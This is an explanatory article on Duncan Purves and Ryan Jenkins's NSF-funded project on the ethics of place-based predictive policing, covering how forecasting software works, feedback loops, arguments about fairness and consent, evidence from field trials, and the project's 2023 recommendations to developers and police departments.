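# The Purves and Jenkins project on the ethics of AI predictive policing

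## What was the project, and what did it produce?

Place-based predictive policing uses software to forecast where and when crime is likely, usually to help a police department decide where to send its patrols. From 2019, two American philosophers, Duncan Purves of the University of Florida and Ryan Jenkins of California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), led a publicly funded study of its ethics. They aimed to examine the complaints against the software and work out what its makers and users should do. They published a research agenda in 2020, several academic papers, a long set of recommendations in 2023 and, in 2025, a test of one technical fix on a commercial system.

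### How the forecasts work

The simplest systems need little information. PredPol, for years the best-known product, used the type, place and time of past crimes. It relied on what criminologists call the near-repeat effect, which Purves, Davis and Gilbert describe in *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* as the tendency of one crime to bring a spike of similar crimes in the same area. PredPol's mathematics came from a model of earthquake aftershocks. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used PredPol to forecast car theft and theft from cars. Officers saw a map with boxes about 500 feet on a side marking the riskiest parts of their beat for that shift, and used it to help decide where to spend the time they had free.

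Other systems use more features, which are the inputs to a forecasting model, such as past burglaries, weather or distance to a bus stop. Joel Caplan and Leslie Kennedy, criminologists at Rutgers University, built Risk Terrain Modeling around features of places that make crime easier. In *Predicting Crime*, a 2023 interview for Cal Poly's magazine, Jenkins told Peña that liquor stores, abandoned buildings, pawn shops and broken lights are common predictors of crime.

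The choice of features affects what police do next. If a department knows only when and where a crime is likely, the obvious response is to send a car, but if it also knows that car thefts cluster on badly lit streets, it can ask the public works department to improve the lighting. Not all features used in Risk Terrain Modeling describe the physical environment, though. One project that forecast shootings in New Jersey included drug arrests and the addresses of known gang members.

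Police also make forecasts about named people, which is a different practice from forecasting places. In a programme called Operation LASER, the LAPD ranked "chronic offenders" by points and circulated bulletins about them to officers. A person could collect points for a violent conviction, a gang affiliation or mere contacts with police. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, added points for involvement in five or more crime reports, even as a witness or victim. Place-based forecasts don't name anyone, but the people who live in the marked areas still get extra police, and most of the ethical problems with these forecasts stem from that.

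How a crime got into the records also matters. Community-reported crimes are those that victims or residents report, for example by an emergency call. Officer-discovered crimes, such as drug possession and loitering, are typically those that officers come across themselves, so the records depend on where police go. A model that learns from officer-discovered crime can create a feedback loop in which forecasts direct patrols, patrols generate records, and those records strengthen the same forecasts. The LAPD chose PredPol partly because it left out arrests. This only partly guards against the problem because, as Purves and colleagues point out, ordinary police reports include both kinds of crime.

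In *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management* (2023), the project's leaders, Purves and Jenkins, prefer the term "place-based algorithmic patrol management" (PAPM) to "predictive policing", which they say has fallen out of favour and is mostly used as a pejorative. The new term is usefully narrower, because the definition Purves had earlier adopted in *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* covers forecasts about individuals as well as places. But it drops the idea of prediction, which is much of what critics object to, and "patrol management" is also how SoundThinking, a company that sells such software, describes its own product.

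### The grant and the people

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the work through two linked awards that began on 1 September 2019. Award 1917707 gave Cal Poly $240,336, according to the NSF record. Award 1917712 went to the University of Florida, whose *Dr. Purves Awarded NSF Grant to Study Ethics of Predictive Policing* lists Florida's share as $269,610 and the total as $509,946. The NSF record lists $266,163 for Florida, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Both records give an end date of August 2022, but the NSF probably extended the grant, since Cal Poly dates the funding to 2019–2023 and the main report came out a year after the recorded end.

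In the award abstract, the researchers list three criticisms of predictive policing: that it repeats racially biased patterns of policing, adds to the burdens of marginalised communities, and infringes the liberties of the people it targets. They promise to examine these claims, propose ethical considerations that others have missed, and write "empirically grounded recommendations" for developing and using the software. They also expect the results to be relevant to algorithms used in criminal sentencing, medical diagnosis and government benefits.

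The project promised best practices from the start, before anyone on the team had examined the objections. That plan favored the conclusion that police could use the software, though it didn't rule out the opposite. By 2023 Purves and Jenkins had written that place-based policing is "here to stay", and they declined to recommend a moratorium. They acknowledged, though, that adoption may be unacceptable where police and developers cannot meet the standards the two set out.

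Three other academics served as senior personnel: Juan Gilbert, a computer scientist at Florida, and the Cal Poly philosophers Patrick Lin and Keith Abney. Seven consultants advised them. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, Lyria Bennett Moses and Andrew Selbst are legal scholars who work on policing or technology. David Boonin and Nick Evans are philosophers. Katerina Hadjimatheou, a criminologist and philosopher, chairs the ethics committee of a British police force. The seventh, Caplan, co-invented Risk Terrain Modeling. Caplan's expertise is clearly relevant, but the project was taking advice from a developer of a method that project members compare favourably with PredPol.

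The broadest consultation took place on 23 and 24 June 2022, at a workshop at Northwestern University. The university's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence, which grew out of a gift from the product-testing company UL, hosted it. Purves and Jenkins list 16 participants:

- one serving police officer, Captain Jonas Baughman of Kansas City
- two technology company staff, Paul Ames of ShotSpotter (now SoundThinking) and Yasser Ibrahim of Axon
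- three civil rights and police reform advocates, all then working at centres at New York University
- four people from Northwestern and one from UL
- three philosophers from other universities
- two policy researchers, from the University of Chicago Crime Lab and the RAND Corporation

Jenkins said in Northwestern Engineering's *Ethical Framework Aims to Reduce Bias in Data-Driven Policing* (2023) that the people in the room had "all of the expertise" needed to start the conversation. Only one of them, Baughman, was a police officer. Baughman had been a crime analyst and had helped create the department's real-time crime centre, experience more closely related to the software than to the work of the patrol officers who have to follow its suggestions.

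The original ambition was larger. *Police may soon be able to predict crime*, Cal Poly's announcement of the grant, gives the team's "ultimate goal" as working directly with departments to make their use of the technology more humane and just. Two years later Purves told Ytori Magazine (2021), a University of Florida publication, that the team was still "hoping to reach police departments to try to start a conversation". Peña reports that the researchers did speak with departments around the country, along with companies, civil rights lawyers and community leaders. These conversations seem to have been consultation rather than partnership, and no department is among the project's named collaborators.

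The software company ShotSpotter was more closely involved in the project. Ames ran product development there, and the 2023 framework focuses on two products, one of which is ShotSpotter's ResourceRouter. The company later co-authored the project's technical test.

### What came out of it

The main outputs, in rough order, were these:

- **June 2020:** "Winning the Battle, Losing the War", an article on predictive policing in *The Philosopher's Magazine*.
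- **September 2020:** "Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Predictive Policing: A Roadmap for Research", the first-year report.
- **April 2021:** Alikhademi, Drobina and colleagues (2021), in *A review of predictive policing from the perspective of fairness*, survey technical definitions of fairness and ask how they apply to crime forecasting. Purves and Gilbert are among the authors.
- **After the 2020 roadmap:** *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, in which Purves argues that the focus on biased data has crowded out questions of fair distribution and consent.
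- **Also after the roadmap:** *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, the final version of the paper by Purves and colleagues, which covers bias, choice of data, standards of success, opacity and accountability.
- **May 2023:** a public video, Jenkins, in *Does Predictive Policing Make Us All Safer?*, on weighing safety against unfair burdens.
- **August 2023:** the 2023 framework, about 90 pages with 63 voluntary recommendations.
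- **December 2025:** "A Debiasing Technique for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management", in the journal *Criminal Justice Ethics*, which reports the test on a commercial system.

The two reports have the strongest link to the grant. Purves and Jenkins cite both award numbers in the 2023 framework, and Cal Poly credits the Foundation for the 2020 roadmap. The three academic papers in the middle of the list are in the Foundation's public repository, so the Foundation probably supported them, though not necessarily through this grant. Cal Poly's list gives no funding credit for the 2025 paper, which appeared more than three years after the recorded end of the awards.

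The 2020 roadmap is a 30-page document that consists more of questions than answers. The project team calls it the "initial findings" of a three-year project, in a passage reproduced in Crimbrary's *Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Policing* (2020). According to Cal Poly's *Should Police Be Able to Predict Crime?*, Purves and Jenkins open with three issues that recur throughout: bias, the obligations of technology companies, and what society counts as crime. The third issue matters to forecasting because a department that asks for forecasts of loitering has already decided part of what counts as crime, and has committed itself to data that officers mostly generate themselves.

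The authors then group their questions by who would have to answer them, starting with designers and developers, then police departments and officers, and finally policymakers. They mark theoretical problems, practical problems and factual claims that still needed study. Purves said the team was surprised at "how under-studied some of these questions were".

For developers, Jenkins asked how a technology could be "democratic and accountable" from the beginning. Technology ethicists call this kind of approach value-sensitive design, which means building moral values into a technology's requirements and settling conflicts between them during design. A team following it would decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness before choosing its data, instead of auditing a finished product.

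Purves and Jenkins wrote in 2023 that they were addressing developers, police departments and community advocates, not lawmakers. This was a change from the roadmap, whose three-part scheme did not include advocates. Questions about legislation largely dropped out.

### What became of the software

PredPol grew out of work by the LAPD and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010, and became the most widely used predictive policing product in the country. Jillian Snider of the R Street Institute, a think tank, recounts that when Atlanta police tried it in two zones in 2013, crime fell by 8 and 9 percent there and rose in the zones without it. A before-and-after comparison of two zones is weak evidence, and the most favourable study, from 2015, had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol.

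In 2019 the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime, in part because officers had recorded their time in the boxes inconsistently for years. The department dropped PredPol in spring 2020 after long local opposition, giving cost as the official reason. In June 2020 Santa Cruz, the California city where PredPol began, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. Oakland's city council voted unanimously in January 2021 to ban both predictive policing and biometric surveillance.

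PredPol's owners renamed it Geolitica. A 2023 analysis of roughly 23,600 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched reported crime. In August 2023, SoundThinking's chief executive told investors that the company had hired Geolitica's engineers and was negotiating for other parts of the business, Dell Cameron and Dhruv Mehrotra reported in WIRED. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023) quotes their story. A copy of the story in TGN's Newsletter includes a SoundThinking spokesperson's statement that Geolitica would cease operations at the end of the year.

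Purves and Jenkins published their framework that same August with two products in mind, ResourceRouter and Geolitica. The timing was awkward because ResourceRouter's maker was already absorbing Geolitica.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many departments use such software. Cal Poly put the number at more than 60 in 2020. The digital rights group EFF counted around 38 cities using PredPol in 2021. By August 2023, EFF's Atlas of Surveillance listed 196 agencies that "use or have used" predictive policing, including programmes that had already closed and ones that made forecasts about people. These counts measure different things, so we can't tell from them whether use rose or fell.

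Snider judged in July 2026 that standalone predictive policing "has largely receded" while forecasting has moved into larger packages. SoundThinking sells it within a suite of products, and vendors now talk of "data fusion" and "real-time intelligence". At a June 2024 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, had already suggested that prediction might soon come "baked in" to programs that officers use every day, whether or not they had chosen it. If so, a city council would find prediction harder to ban, and a department might never make a separate decision to buy it, which is when many of the project's recommendations would apply.

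## When may police use crime forecasts?

In "Fairness in Algorithmic Policing", Purves argues that police can use forecasts fairly if enough people in the flagged areas accept the extra attention, or if the department responds with something less burdensome than patrols. Purves assumes that states may have police forces, that departments adopt the software in good faith, and that officers on patrol don't abuse residents. If the practice can be unfair even under these assumptions, a department can't answer a complaint of unfairness by promising better behaviour.

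### Why biased data doesn't settle the question

The usual objection is that racially biased arrests set off a feedback loop that keeps sending officers back to the same Black neighbourhoods. Bernard Harcourt, a critic of statistical policing, adds that the loop can start without biased records. Policing is like sampling, so a group that police watch more closely will account for a growing share of arrests even if the first forecast was accurate.

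Purves accepts that this can happen but denies that it happens with every system. A driver who finds their car missing, for example, reports the theft without knowing the thief's race. Crime reports from the public may even err in the other direction. In a Cato Institute survey, 78% of white Americans said they would definitely report a violent crime they witnessed, against 54% of African Americans, so a model that learns from such reports might send too few officers to Black neighbourhoods. Purves argues that the charge of bias is often inconclusive because critics have to establish it for each system.

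This is not enough to justify using the software. Car theft is a favourable example, and a department that forecasts drug offences has no similar defence. Outsiders also often can't get the data that would settle the question.

### How an accurate forecast can be unfair

Purves therefore supposes that the forecasts are accurate and argues as follows:

1. Police pay more attention to the areas a forecast marks, so innocent people there run a higher risk of a mistaken stop, search or arrest, and in the extreme case of death.
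2. Where those areas are mostly Black, innocent Black people carry more than their share of that risk.
3. Justice requires innocent people to share the burdens of law enforcement roughly equally, whatever their race, even if an unequal split would prevent more crime.
4. So the practice can be unfair even when the forecasts are right.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which Purves takes from the debate about racial profiling. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because an officer who profiles drivers uses race as a reason to stop them, while place-based software need not use race at all. Someone who objects to profiling only because it singles people out by race could reject premise 3 and have no complaint about the forecasts.

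David Boonin, a consultant on the project, and Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser give a different reply in their work on profiling. They argue that an unequal burden is not unfair if the people who bear it gain more than they lose. Black Americans made up 13.3% of the US population in 2015 but 52.3% of the homicide victims whose race the FBI recorded. If patrols reduce crime where officers go, the neighbourhoods where people are stopped also become safer.

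### What consent adds

Purves responds with an idea from the philosopher Jonathan Parry. In Parry's example, someone is sawing through an elevator cable, and a bystander could save the passenger by shooting the attacker. The passenger, a committed pacifist, refuses. Parry thinks the bystander may not shoot, because people can stop others from using their welfare to justify harm, a power Parry calls prudential exclusion. If there are five passengers and one accepts rescue, that passenger's life is enough to justify shooting the attacker. But if the rescue endangers innocent people, the benefits have to be much larger than the harm, so it matters how many passengers have refused.

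Purves treats policing as a rescue of this last kind. Suppose, for example, that extra patrols in a neighbourhood prevent 100 burglaries a year and cause 30 mistaken stops of innocent residents, and suppose, crudely, that one burglary is as bad as one stop. If everyone accepts the patrols, 100 prevented burglaries are weighed against 30 stops. If half the residents validly refuse, and the burglaries would have fallen evenly on everyone, only 50 of the prevented burglaries count, but all 30 stops still do.

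The department can improve this balance in two ways. It can win over more residents, so that perhaps 90 of the prevented burglaries count, or it can address the burglaries with better locks and lighting. If locks and lighting prevent just as many burglaries with only five mistaken stops, the balance is 50 to 5 even though half the residents still refuse. Purves concludes that police must seek the community's buy-in and prefer interventions other than enforcement.

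Suppose that the forecasts mark the streets around a stadium, where thieves break into visitors' cars. Residents get the same 30 stops, but the visitors who benefit live in the suburbs. Boonin's reply fails here by its own standard, because the people who carry the burden aren't the ones who gain. The visitors' consent doesn't help, since they would be agreeing to a burden on somebody else. Purves says little about such cases and assumes that effective patrols mainly benefit the places they go to. But in Los Angeles, PredPol targeted car crimes, whose victims may well live elsewhere.

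Not every refusal is valid. Purves would disregard one that rested on the officer's race, for instance, and accepts that citizens normally have some duty to put up with effective policing. But Purves gives three reasons why many Black Americans could reasonably refuse:

- People whom society has denied a fair share of its benefits may owe it less cooperation, an argument that Purves takes from the philosopher Tommie Shelby.
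- Experience gives them grounds for distrust. In one survey, 39% of Black Americans knew someone whom police had physically mistreated.
- Parents and grandparents have a duty to protect young relatives, and heavier patrols may put those relatives at risk.

How many people refuse is much less clear. Purves found no survey of attitudes to predictive policing and relies instead on a 2020 Gallup poll, in which 81% of Black Americans wanted police to spend the same or more time in their area and 19% wanted less. The 19% is a substantial minority, but it doesn't suggest that most residents would refuse. Purves also doesn't say how much refusal is too much.

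Purves's argument also applies more broadly than its title suggests, because it sets a condition on concentrated patrols in general. An analyst who uses a paper map to send extra cars to the same streets creates the same burdens and needs the same consent. Software matters to the argument mainly because it makes such patrols easier to organise and harder to explain.

### Problems that fairness leaves open

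The fairness argument covers racial bias at length but goes into less detail on the other four challenges in *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, which Purves and Gilbert wrote with the philosopher Jeremy Davis.

Police departments choose what data to use, what to use forecasts for, and when to consult them. A department can use a forecast early, to decide which districts get officers, or late, to pick blocks within a district it has already staffed. Early use is more likely to put whole minority communities under scrutiny. Late use avoids this, although in an earlier draft Purves and colleagues conceded that officers may have been biased when they chose the districts. Departments also choose to forecast street crime and largely leave out white-collar crime, so they judge the software only by its effect on street crime.

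Purves and Jenkins ask whether software only has to beat current practice to count as a success. If current arrests are discriminatory, software that leaves the pattern unchanged is hardly a success. But a department that waits for something much better may keep using a worse method in the meantime.

Crime forecasts lack transparency, partly because vendors keep their code secret and partly because the models are complicated. The sociologist Sarah Brayne spent time with LAPD officers who used forecasting software, and most admitted that they didn't know how it worked. Human judgement is opaque too, as Purves acknowledges, but a resident can at least ask an analyst to justify a decision.

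Accountability is weak because many departments can buy these systems without a public vote. Courts help little, since police need no particular suspicion to watch a street. Outside audits are better, but a company can pick a friendly auditor or exaggerate a narrow result. For example, HireVue, which sells software for job interviews, used a largely positive audit of one product to suggest that its whole system had passed. Citizen councils can advise police, but police can ignore them. A more demanding option is to require elected officials to approve a system before police buy it. Weak accountability also undermines consent, because residents can't meaningfully accept a system they can't examine or refuse.

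### Four conditions of legitimacy

In the 2023 framework, Purves and Jenkins ask what the software does to police legitimacy, the moral permission of a police force to exercise political power over citizens. Respect for constitutional rights is the minimum. They add four conditions:

- Competence: the force must be reasonably good at preventing crime and disorder. A force that never solved a case would fail.
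- Proportionality: its methods must not cause more harm than they prevent.
- Equality: it must enforce the law equally against all groups and protect them equally.
- Public trust: it must keep the public's trust and support, which help it prevent crime and also matter in themselves, because police are servants of the public.

Purves and Jenkins also expect a police force to look for evidence that it meets these conditions, since it can't know otherwise. Their example is New York's policy of stopping and frisking people on suspicion. The stops did real harm, and the department failed to consider how little evidence there was that they reduced crime.

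Consent is weaker in the framework than it was in Purves's paper, where a valid refusal removes a benefit from the calculation whether or not the police like it. The framework relies on trust, which comes in degrees and which police can try to raise with meetings and better explanations. A department that can't use the software without irreparably damaging trust "should consider alternative means of crime analysis", which is mild advice for a breach of legitimacy.

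In *Technological Disruption and the Backfire Objection to Predictive Policing*, Jenkins raises an objection based on trust that doesn't depend on forecasts being biased or inaccurate. Forecasts may help in the short run but make residents trust the police less. If fewer people then come forward as witnesses, for example, the police and the courts work less well, and the software may end up undermining the policing it was meant to help.

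This prediction could be wrong. To test it, researchers would have to measure trust and cooperation as well as crime, which none of the three studies below did. If residents responded by reporting fewer crimes, the damage would look like a success in a study that counted reported crimes.

### Do forecasts reduce crime?

Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the model behind PredPol, which was adapted from earthquake forecasting. They first compared its accuracy with that of police analysts, on days when officers didn't act on the predictions. For each shift, the model and the analyst each marked twenty boxes measuring 150 by 150 metres. In one Los Angeles division, the model's boxes contained 4.7% of the relevant crimes and the analyst's 2.1%. In two districts of Kent, in England, the model's boxes contained 9.8% and 6.8%, compared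 with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's. The model did better in all three areas but still missed more than 90% of the crimes.

The field trial covered 510 days across three Los Angeles divisions. Each day a random draw decided whether officers got the model's map or the analyst's, and the officers didn't know that there were two kinds. The researchers estimated how crime varied with the minutes officers spent in the boxes marked on the maps. On the model's days, every 1,000 extra minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, out of about 58 expected with no such patrols. This 7.4% reduction was the headline result, but it doesn't compare the model's days with the analyst's.

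The random draw determined which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went when they had time, and they have more time on quiet days, which may explain some of the link between patrols and low crime. The link was about half as strong on days when officers got the analyst's map and was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its margin of error.

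Crime levels were nearly the same whether police used the model's map or the analyst's. In the Foothill division, the researchers counted 346 crimes on 62 days with the model's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. The trial is good evidence that the model predicts crime better than an analyst does, but it gives little reason to think that switching to the model reduces crime. Two of the seven researchers co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board.

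The Philadelphia trial had more independent authors. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard at roll-call which areas the software had flagged. In the second, a marked car also patrolled those areas, and in the third, an unmarked car did. The fourth group policed as usual without the software. The trial ran for three months on property crime and three on violent crime.

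With marked cars, property crime in the target areas was 31% lower than in the comparison districts, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.208). The 95% interval runs from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. No approach clearly reduced violent crime. The main difficulty was that very little crime occurs in a few city blocks during one eight-hour shift. During the property-crime phase, the target areas in all five comparison districts had only 68 crimes combined.

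The trial is also better evidence about patrol tactics than about forecasting. No district had a dedicated car without the software, so any benefit might have come from the car alone. The trial is still somewhat relevant to ResourceRouter because ShotSpotter bought the software, HunchLab, in 2018.

### Who gets arrested?

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) found clearer effects with a different design. An unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people used PredPol, and in November 2019 it added burglaries to the crimes that determined its daytime boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers saw before the change with similar boxes that they didn't see afterwards. This is a natural experiment rather than a randomised trial, so it depends on the change being unrelated to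 crime trends.

Serious violent and property crime fell by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that it moved to neighboring areas. Each district had 24 boxes per shift, so this is roughly one crime prevented per district every two weeks of day shifts, which is a real but small benefit if the result holds up.

Racial disparities in arrests also grew, both for serious violent crimes and in traffic incidents. The disparity for serious violent crimes grew because arrests of white people fell, while Jabri found suggestive evidence that arrests of Black people rose in traffic incidents. The traffic result is more troubling for the equality condition, since officers have wide discretion over whom to stop and the forecasts weren't about traffic.

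An earlier study of PredPol, which Purves and colleagues cite, compared the software with human analysts and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. This result and Jabri's could both be right, because Jabri compared marked boxes with boxes that officers weren't told to patrol. Arrests may be no more unequal when police use the software than when they use an analyst's map, but more unequal in both cases than when they leave an area alone.

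The weak evidence that forecasts reduce crime barely affects whether a department meets the competence condition, which sets a low standard for the force as a whole. It matters much more for the proportionality condition, because a department that imposes extra stops must show that it prevents more harm than it causes, and these studies show only a small and uncertain benefit.

### Would a trial be unethical?

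Purves and Jenkins say that developers should ideally run randomised trials, but also that such a trial is an experiment on a community and "would certainly not pass" ethical review. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the trials that researchers have run, including those the framework cites. One trial, in Philadelphia, had a grant from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm.

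Residents can't easily opt out of an experiment on their street, which is a real concern, but how serious it is depends on what the trial compares. In Los Angeles, officers would have followed an analyst's map anyway, and the random draw only decided which map they used. A department that buys the software without a trial exposes residents to the same patrols and learns less from them. By Purves's own reasoning, it is sensible to demand community consent before ordinary use as well as before a trial.

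The framework's short list of trials wrongly describes a 2016 study by Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood as a randomised trial of place-based software. The study's subtitle is "A Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of Chicago's Predictive Policing Pilot", and the pilot used a list of people, a kind of system the framework explicitly sets aside. Without this study, the list has only two trials, one in Los Angeles and one in Shreveport, Louisiana. It also omits the Philadelphia trial, which would have been more relevant than the Chicago study.

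Purves and Jenkins suggest building on established findings as a substitute for trials, such as evidence that a patrol deters the most crime when it stays in a hot spot for about 10 to 15 minutes. This is sensible advice for designing a system, but following it doesn't show whether the finished product works better than a department's old map. Purves and Jenkins accept that reasonable people may think it insufficient.

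### The case for a moratorium

Kate Robertson, Cynthia Khoo and Yolanda Song endorsed a moratorium in a 2020 human rights analysis of policing in Canada. They argue, in a passage Purves quotes, that every encounter with police puts a marginalised person's rights at risk. If so, it seems fair to require, as a moratorium does, that whoever wants to create more encounters first show that those encounters do enough good. The harm from a moratorium falls on the victims of any crimes that forecasts would have prevented, and by Jabri's figures that harm is small but not zero.

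No amount of proof would satisfy some critics. Hamid Khan, who directs the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, wants to abolish the police, and on that view better software only makes an unjust institution more effective. Purves sets abolition aside for the sake of argument, which is legitimate in a paper about one practice, but the project therefore leaves Khan's objection unanswered.

Purves and Jenkins partly answer those who want a pause. They concede that adoption may be unacceptable where their standards can't be met, and they call their advice compatible with a moratorium. Such guidance can reduce harm in cities that would use forecasts anyway. The framework also says that the natural first question about a new technology is whether it will benefit society, but sets that question aside because these systems have been in use for over a decade. Long use isn't evidence of benefit, and cities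 can stop using the systems, as several already had.

The larger gap in the framework is that it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a department meets the standards. It sets no deadline and names no body that could order a halt. Where the software damages public approval or leads to unequal enforcement, its first recommendation is to modify the system. Critics who want a pause think a department shouldn't start using the software until it has shown that it qualifies. Given the evidence about crime and arrests, and how little is known about whether residents consent, the project's own standards seem to support that position for any department that hasn't yet adopted the software.

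## What does the project tell developers and police to do?

In the 2023 framework, Purves and Jenkins address most of their advice to developers, who choose the data and design the screens that officers later use.

### The method

The approach comes from an earlier paper. Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Separating facts and evaluation*, proposed judging a machine-learning system by the goals and values of the field that uses it, and collecting the facts before making the judgement. For policing, this gives three steps:

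1. Identify the values of the field. Police should prevent crime and disorder, ideally before it happens, while respecting constitutional rights and staying legitimate.
2. Gather facts about the data, the algorithm and the way people use the system, such as what the data are supposed to represent and what actions they will inform.
3. Judge the system against those values.

The values have to come from the field because the same fact can be harmless in one field and serious in another. A viewer gets bored if a film service keeps suggesting the same kind of film, but if patrol software keeps suggesting the same street, police may stop its residents more often.

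Purves and Jenkins partly mix the steps, putting most of their recommendations in the part on gathering facts. They never reach a verdict on ResourceRouter or Geolitica, so a department that wants one has to carry out the third step itself.

The framework mostly fits the description of "value-sensitive design", though its main text doesn't use the term. Purves and Jenkins want developers to put ethical requirements, such as an acceptable level of bias, into the product specification alongside speed and computing cost. They also cite a chapter by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel on conflicts in "design for values", a closely related approach. But their analysis starts when the developer already has the data. A team that practised value-sensitive design from the beginning would also ask whether anyone should collect the data.

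### Choosing crimes and data

A developer first has to decide which crimes to forecast. Purves and Jenkins recommend crimes that cluster in particular places, that patrols can deter, and that residents want police to prioritise. Fraud and domestic violence are poor choices because a passing patrol car does little to prevent them.

Nuisance crimes such as loitering are more tempting to forecast because they happen in public, they cluster, and police have plenty of records of them. But officers discover most of these crimes themselves, and residents may not care much about them. Jenkins acknowledged to Peña that communities might still want fewer of them. In that case, a department can ask residents where the problem is and doesn't need a forecast.

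Developers should also leave officer-discovered crime out of the data. Police record systems often, but not always, label each crime as discovered or reported, so Purves and Jenkins want the label to be standard. The advice is practical, as they know of one developer that already leaves this data out. It trains its system on three to five years of emergency calls and crime records, keeps back six months of data for testing, and retrains the system about once a month. The software in the Philadelphia trial also used reports from victims and no arrest data, as Jerry Ratcliffe explained at the workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025).

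Crimes that officers find are still real crimes, so leaving these records out may make it harder to predict others. The records could also help to check the model. If it gives each area in a group a 20% chance of a crime, officers there should come across one about 20% of the time. But a patrol that deters crime will make an accurate forecast seem wrong, which weakens this check.

Purves and Jenkins advise developers against combining different crimes in one forecast unless the same response suits all of them. A developer with too few robberies to find a pattern may combine them with burglaries and car thefts. The combined group is easier to forecast, but the crimes may have different causes and need different responses. A patrol that deters street robbery, for example, may do nothing about burglaries through unlocked back doors. If developers follow this advice, some crimes will be too rare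 to forecast well.

### How a feedback loop develops

Purves and Jenkins describe the feedback loop in six steps, starting with a model that has no racial bias:

1. The model learns from unbiased arrest records and correctly places most of the relevant crime in one neighbourhood.
2. It recommends a lot of patrol time there.
3. Officers on those patrols notice more, stop more people and make more arrests.
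4. The developer uses the new records to retrain the model.
5. Because officers spent most of their time in that neighbourhood, it makes up too large a share of the records.
6. The retrained model recommends even more patrols there, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose two districts have 110 and 100 offences in a month, and residents report half the offences in each. The department sends its spare patrols to the first district, where they discover 20 offences that nobody had reported.

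| | First district | Second district | First district's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual offences | 110 | 100 | 52.4% |
| Community-reported | 55 | 50 | 52.4% |
| Officer-discovered | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| All records | 75 | 50 | 60% |

The first district has 52.4% of the crime but 60% of the records, so the department now has what looks like good evidence for sending the patrols back. If the 20 discovered offences are labelled in the records, the developer can remove them, and the district's share of the records returns to 52.4%.

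This works only because residents of both districts report the same proportion of offences. Suppose people in the first district trust the police less and report 40%, while people in the second report 60%. The first district then produces 44 reports and the second 60. The first district's share falls to 42.3%, and the model ranks the districts in the wrong order. Putting the 20 discovered offences back would happen to raise the share to nearly the right figure, 51.6%.

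Purves and Jenkins tell developers to audit all their data, including community reports. They also want departments to survey residents regularly about crime and the police, as Chicago does each month. Without such surveys, a department can't tell whether a rise in emergency calls means more crime or more trust in the police. The surveys are expensive and have to cover small areas to be useful.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed in 2016 that police records can badly skew a model's forecasts. They ran a real forecasting algorithm on the drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded. The algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods. But when they estimated drug use from public health and census data, they found it spread across much of the city. Lum summarises the study in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (Human Rights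 Data Analysis Group, 2016).

The study was a simulation that assumed people commit drug crimes where they live, but dealing often happens elsewhere. Drug offences are also close to a worst case, since victims rarely report them. The study strongly supports leaving such offences out of forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about a system that forecasts burglary from victims' reports.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and colleagues (2017) used a mathematical model to prove why the loop occurs. In the model, police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Adding residents' reports to officers' own records weakens the loop but can't eliminate it, so a developer has to remove or correct the officers' records. Their correction changes only the data going into the software, so in principle a department could use it without seeing the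 vendor's code.

Purves and Jenkins are more concerned about what officers do on repeated patrols than about the patrols themselves, which they don't object to because some places do have more crime. They cite survey evidence that formal contacts, such as questioning and arrests, lower residents' approval of the police, while informal conversations raise it.

### Spreading patrols out

Even with good data, officers may return to the same few streets because crime is concentrated there. Purves and Jenkins suggest several ways to limit this.

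One recommendation is to choose patrol areas partly at random. The software could identify 40 high-risk areas, for example, and show officers a random 20 of them each day. Patrols would then sometimes miss the most likely place for a crime. But Bernard Harcourt has argued that concentrating patrols can backfire, because people with few alternatives to crime may respond less to enforcement than people with many. If moving a patrol prevents two crimes in a poor district and allows three in a richer one, total crime goes up. Nobody has shown that this happens with place-based forecasts, so the argument is only a reason for caution. Random selection also has a benefit that Purves and Jenkins overlook. It lets a department test whether patrols work by comparing high-risk areas that got them with similar areas that didn't.

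The software could also apply a cooling-off penalty to areas that officers have just visited. Suppose one area has a risk score of 30 and another has 22, and a visit subtracts 12 points, with the penalty halving each day. After a patrol visits the first area, its score drops to 18, so the next patrol goes to the second. A day later the first area is back at 24 and has priority again. The penalty could lead police to neglect a place that needs them, so Purves and Jenkins would let a very confident forecast of serious crime override it. This exception could undo the remedy, because a model caught in a feedback loop will be most confident about the places where it has already sent officers.

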